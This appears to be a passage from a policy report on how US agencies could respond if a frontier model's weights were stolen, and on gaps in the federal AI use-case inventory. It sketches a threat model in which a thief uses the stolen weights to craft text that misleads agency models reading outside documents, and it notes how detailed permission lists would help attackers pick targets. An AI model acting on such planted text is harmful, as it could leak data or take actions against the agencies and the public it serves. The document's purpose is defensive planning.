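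A small agency would struggle to get these terms from a frontier developer. The GSA is in a better position because it could add them to its shared clause when it begins the formal rulemaking. In the June consultation, it asked whether the clause dealt adequately with covert changes to a model under foreign control, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It could ask the same about covert copying in the round of public comments that the rulemaking will include.

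### What an agency could do with a warning

On the first day, the agency could limit what a misled model can do. It could block the model from contacting outside addresses and require a person's approval before an agent sends email, changes records or makes a payment. These steps work even if the agency doesn't know what the thief's attacks look like. They also look like routine maintenance, so they are unlikely to alert anyone.

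Next, the agency could reduce how much text from outsiders the model reads. Staff could read the most important documents themselves for a while, or the agency could use a tested model from another lineage. The model could continue with internal work such as drafting memos, as long as the files it reads don't contain outside text.

The agency should also review the model's work since the earliest likely date of the theft. An export office that had used the model to summarize 50,000 applications since then could have an unrelated model summarize them again for about one cent each, or $500 in total. If the two summaries differed on an important fact in 4% of cases, staff would have 2,000 applications to check, which would take 167 hours at five minutes each. Most of the differences would be ordinary errors, but staff should look more closely where the first summary left out a buyer's address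 that was in the application. The check would miss any attack that misled both models.

Code written by programming agents needs a separate review, since replacing the model wouldn't fix it. Reviewers could start with code that controls logins, payments or access to files, and with changes an agent made after reading outside material.

The agency would also need to ask the developer for help. The developer has the same weights as the thief, so it can search for attacks that work, train the next version to resist them and supply a filter for the most common ones. The agency should have the developer test those attacks on the replacement before lifting its restrictions, since a new version trained from the stolen model may share some of its weaknesses.

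## Whether governments can see how far they depend on one model

When a developer warns that someone has stolen a model, officials first have to find the offices that run it. Agencies faced a similar search in March 2026, when they had to remove Claude. The US government publishes a yearly AI use-case inventory, but agencies fill it in by task and product, so it rarely shows which model each use relies on.

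### What agencies have to report

President Trump created the inventory by executive order in December 2020, and Congress wrote it into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. OMB issues the instructions, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until December 22, 2025 to report to OMB and until January 28, 2026 to publish. OMB then combined the results into one file, which it last updated on April 14.

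The file leaves out a lot:

- The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so GenAI.mil's roughly 2 million users don't appear. GAO (2022) advised the Pentagon to plan its own inventory process, and the Pentagon agreed.
- Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems, along with most basic and applied research.
- Agencies can withhold from the public anything that open-records law protects.

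For an ordinary entry, OMB asks for the vendor's name but not which model the system runs. It also asks about the system's purpose, outputs and stage of development, the data behind it, whether it handles personal information, and whether the use is "high-impact", which broadly means that an important decision rests mainly on the AI's output.

Agencies can report even less about everyday commercial AI. OMB lists 20 common uses, such as drafting documents and summarizing reports, that an agency can report once even if many offices have them. OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), from a small workplace-safety commission, shows that the form has columns for the product and the estimated number of users. In USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), the US International Trade Commission entered "M365 Copilot" and "1-100" for several uses. The 20 uses include writing code and managing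 security controls, where a misled model could do lasting damage.

### Counting the 2025 inventory

No one appears to have published a count of the entries that name a model, so the table uses two analyses of OMB's file: Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) and AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*.

| Entries | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
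| All | 3,611 | 100% |
| In full use | 1,040 | 29% |
| Using a version of Microsoft's Copilot | 102 | 2.8% |
| Mentioning Claude | 25 | 0.7% |
| High-impact | 445 | 12% |
| High-impact, with something in the vendor field | 115 | 26% of high-impact entries |

AI Analytics' companion register, *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, lists the 115 vendor names. In a hand count of the first 113, eleven were placeholders such as "AI Service Provider" or "Law Enforcement Sensitive (LES)". NEC, a Japanese company that makes facial recognition software, appeared most often, in nine of the other 102 (about 9%). Microsoft and Axon, which sells police cameras, appeared five times each, and OpenAI four times. None of the 113 entries had a language model in its vendor or system name, although an agency might have mentioned one in its longer descriptions.

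Counts like these are easy to get wrong. One agency wrote "Open AI" with a space, and another wrote "Microsoft / OpenAI", which counts toward both companies. A text search for "nec" would also find "connect". A search for "high-impact" would find 555 entries instead of 445, because it would include 110 that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Almost two thirds of the 115 entries in the vendor sample concern law enforcement, so NEC's lead is weak evidence of which chatbots the government depends on.

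The total number of entries is a poor measure of how much AI agencies use. NASA's entries rose from 18 in 2024 to 425 in 2025, which accounted for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use hadn't changed much and that it had started listing research projects (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

Entries also differ greatly in size. FedScoop quotes an OMB official as saying that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. There are about two dozen such agencies, so the total is at least 180,000 people. An agency can report its share in a few lines of the short form.

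### One product, several models

A product's name may not reveal which model it uses. The State Department kept the name StateChat for its chatbot when it switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after the president's order against Anthropic, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). The switch came about a month after agencies had to publish their inventories. OMB only encourages agencies to update them during the year, so an entry that named Claude in January could have been wrong by early March.

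MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* reports that StateChat had more than 62,000 users at 98% of US diplomatic posts by June 2026. The State Department's public inventory has 60 entries. If StateChat is one of them, it accounts for less than 2% of the inventory, but a successful attack on its model could affect nearly every post.

Contractors can make it harder to see which model an agency depends on. Two of the Justice Department's high-impact entries list Palantir as the vendor and don't name a model. Palantir's software may not use a language model in those cases, but the Pentagon's version of Maven ran on Claude, so the vendor's name alone isn't enough to tell. "M365 Copilot" is just as ambiguous, because Microsoft offers models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in its Copilot products. A security specialist quoted by VentureBeat described AI dependencies as "embedded inside other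 vendors' features" and said customers often don't know which model they are using.

Agencies can record an indirect dependence. In its entry for Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app, Immigration and Customs Enforcement explained that it has no contract with NEC and uses NEC's software through Customs and Border Protection. Anyone searching for users of NEC's software would find that entry, but a search for Claude or GPT-4.1 would miss every office that had named only the product built on the model.

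### What auditors found

The inventory is also unreliable about what it does cover. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), auditors found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories they checked. Two agencies had listed items they later decided weren't AI.

The most detailed audit is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examined the internal AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as of June 2025. The inventory had 126 active uses, of which 61 were suitable for publication. The rest were sensitive or exempt research. GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries. More than a quarter of entries didn't state an expected benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development.

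GAO found two problems with the IRS's AI inventory that would matter more after a theft. The IRS had left out some AI obtained through contractors, including tools for building criminal cases and ID.me's identity checks. It was also slow to add entries. Work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats began in November 2022, but the IRS didn't add it to the inventory until June 2025, 31 months later. A commercial model could have gone through several versions in that time.

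The IRS had a procedure for checking inventory entries but suspended it in early 2025 after losing staff. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 GAO report on small-business programs, found that the Small Business Administration didn't publish its first inventory until March 2026, more than five years after the executive order, and that its officials couldn't explain the delay.

Entries can also disappear. FedScoop noticed that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service, was in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 one. The omission doesn't show whether the FBI had stopped using it. OMB's 2025 instructions partly address this by requiring agencies to list a discontinued use once more, marked as retired. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that some agencies don't give their entries permanent ID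 numbers, which makes it hard to track a system whose name changes.

### Bills of materials

Software engineers already have a format for recording what a product depends on, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the product's components. In 2021 the US Commerce Department set out seven minimum fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other identifiers, which components depend on which, who made the list, and when. That December, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component inside thousands of products. Many organizations spent weeks searching for it because they didn't know which of their programs contained it.

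Such a list could include AI models, and two common SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, already have fields for them. But a supplier normally writes an SBOM when it releases a version of its software, and a cloud service can change the model behind a product without a new release. The SBOM would also need updating each time the model changed.

An agency can also infer less from a model's ancestry than from a program's components. A program that includes Log4j contains Log4j's code, including the flaw. A further-trained model may not have all of its base model's weaknesses, so knowing the base model helps an agency decide what to test but doesn't establish which weaknesses remain.

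### The missing fields

To be useful after a theft, the inventory would need six more fields.

| Missing field | Closest thing OMB asks for now | Use after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Vendor's name | Find the offices that run the stolen weights |
| Lineage | Description of training data | Find the offices that run a relative of the stolen model |
| Host | Name of the system with security approval | Find out who can replace the copy |
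| Data the model reads | Whether it involves personal information | Find the offices where outsiders can plant text, and what they could steal |
| Actions it can take without approval | Description of outputs | Decide which permissions to cut first |
| Tested fallback | Whether a fail-safe exists, for high-impact systems in full use | Decide whether the office can switch the model off today |

StateChat, the State Department's chatbot, shows why a fallback model needs to be tested. The department had another model available within days, but Nextgov/FCW reported that the switch left the chatbot with data only up to May 2024. That is a serious loss for a diplomat asking about current events.

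The inventory would also need to record when each system started and stopped using a model. Suppose that in June 2026 Anthropic had discovered that someone stole Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights in January. The State Department would have had to review StateChat's work from January until it switched from Claude to GPT-4.1. A list of current models would have shown only GPT-4.1, and officials might have concluded that the department was safe.

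The practical objection to adding six questions is that overworked agency staff already leave much of the form blank and would probably leave the new questions blank too. OMB requires information about safeguards such as testing and monitoring for high-impact systems in full use. For each safeguard, about 71% of all high-impact entries have no answer, according to AI Analytics. Some of those entries are for systems that aren't in full use yet, but Brookings found that more than 85% of high-impact systems in full use also lacked some required information.

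Much of this work could be automated or done centrally. Cloud services often return the model's name with each reply, so an agency's software could log it and update the entry. A model's lineage is the same for every customer, so the GSA could get it from the vendor once and share it. Notices of model changes under the GSA's AI clause could also prompt updates. Each office would then need to describe only what its own model reads, what it can do and what would replace it. OMB could start with general-purpose models that many offices share, and leave out tools such as license-plate readers.

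Other registers don't readily solve this problem. New York's covers systems that directly affect the public, and the state's description of it in *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025) mentions the vendor and product but not the model. Canada launched a national register in 2025. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, criticize the American inventory for descriptions that are usually one sentence long, and prefer Canada's approach. A Canadian directive requires a published risk score and impact assessment for automated systems that make administrative decisions about citizens. That is better for people who want to know how a computer judged them, but it does less to show which offices share a model, because the directive may not cover an assistant that only summarizes documents.

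### Who should see the list

A complete public list of the models government offices run, including each model's permissions and data sources, would help an attacker. A spy with a stolen model could look up the offices that run it, choose those where it reads mail from strangers, and see where it can make payments without approval. Outsiders can often find out which model an agency runs, but permissions and data sources are much harder to discover, so publishing those would help an attacker more than publishing the model's name.

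A restricted version could hold the sensitive fields. Under OMB's instructions, an agency can already give OMB a full entry and remove protected details from the public copy. The IRS likewise keeps an internal inventory about twice the size of the part it can publish.

A restricted list could also leak, and a single file describing every agency's AI would be worth stealing. The government could reduce that risk by splitting up the list. CISA might hold only an index of models and the security contact at each agency that runs them, while the agencies kept the details of data and permissions. If a model were stolen, CISA could look it up and warn the right people within the hour. Someone who stole the index would learn which agencies to target but not what their models can do.

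OMB could still publish totals, such as the number of agencies and employees that rely on each model. Congress could then see whether the government was becoming too dependent on one model, without learning or revealing which office would be easiest to attack.
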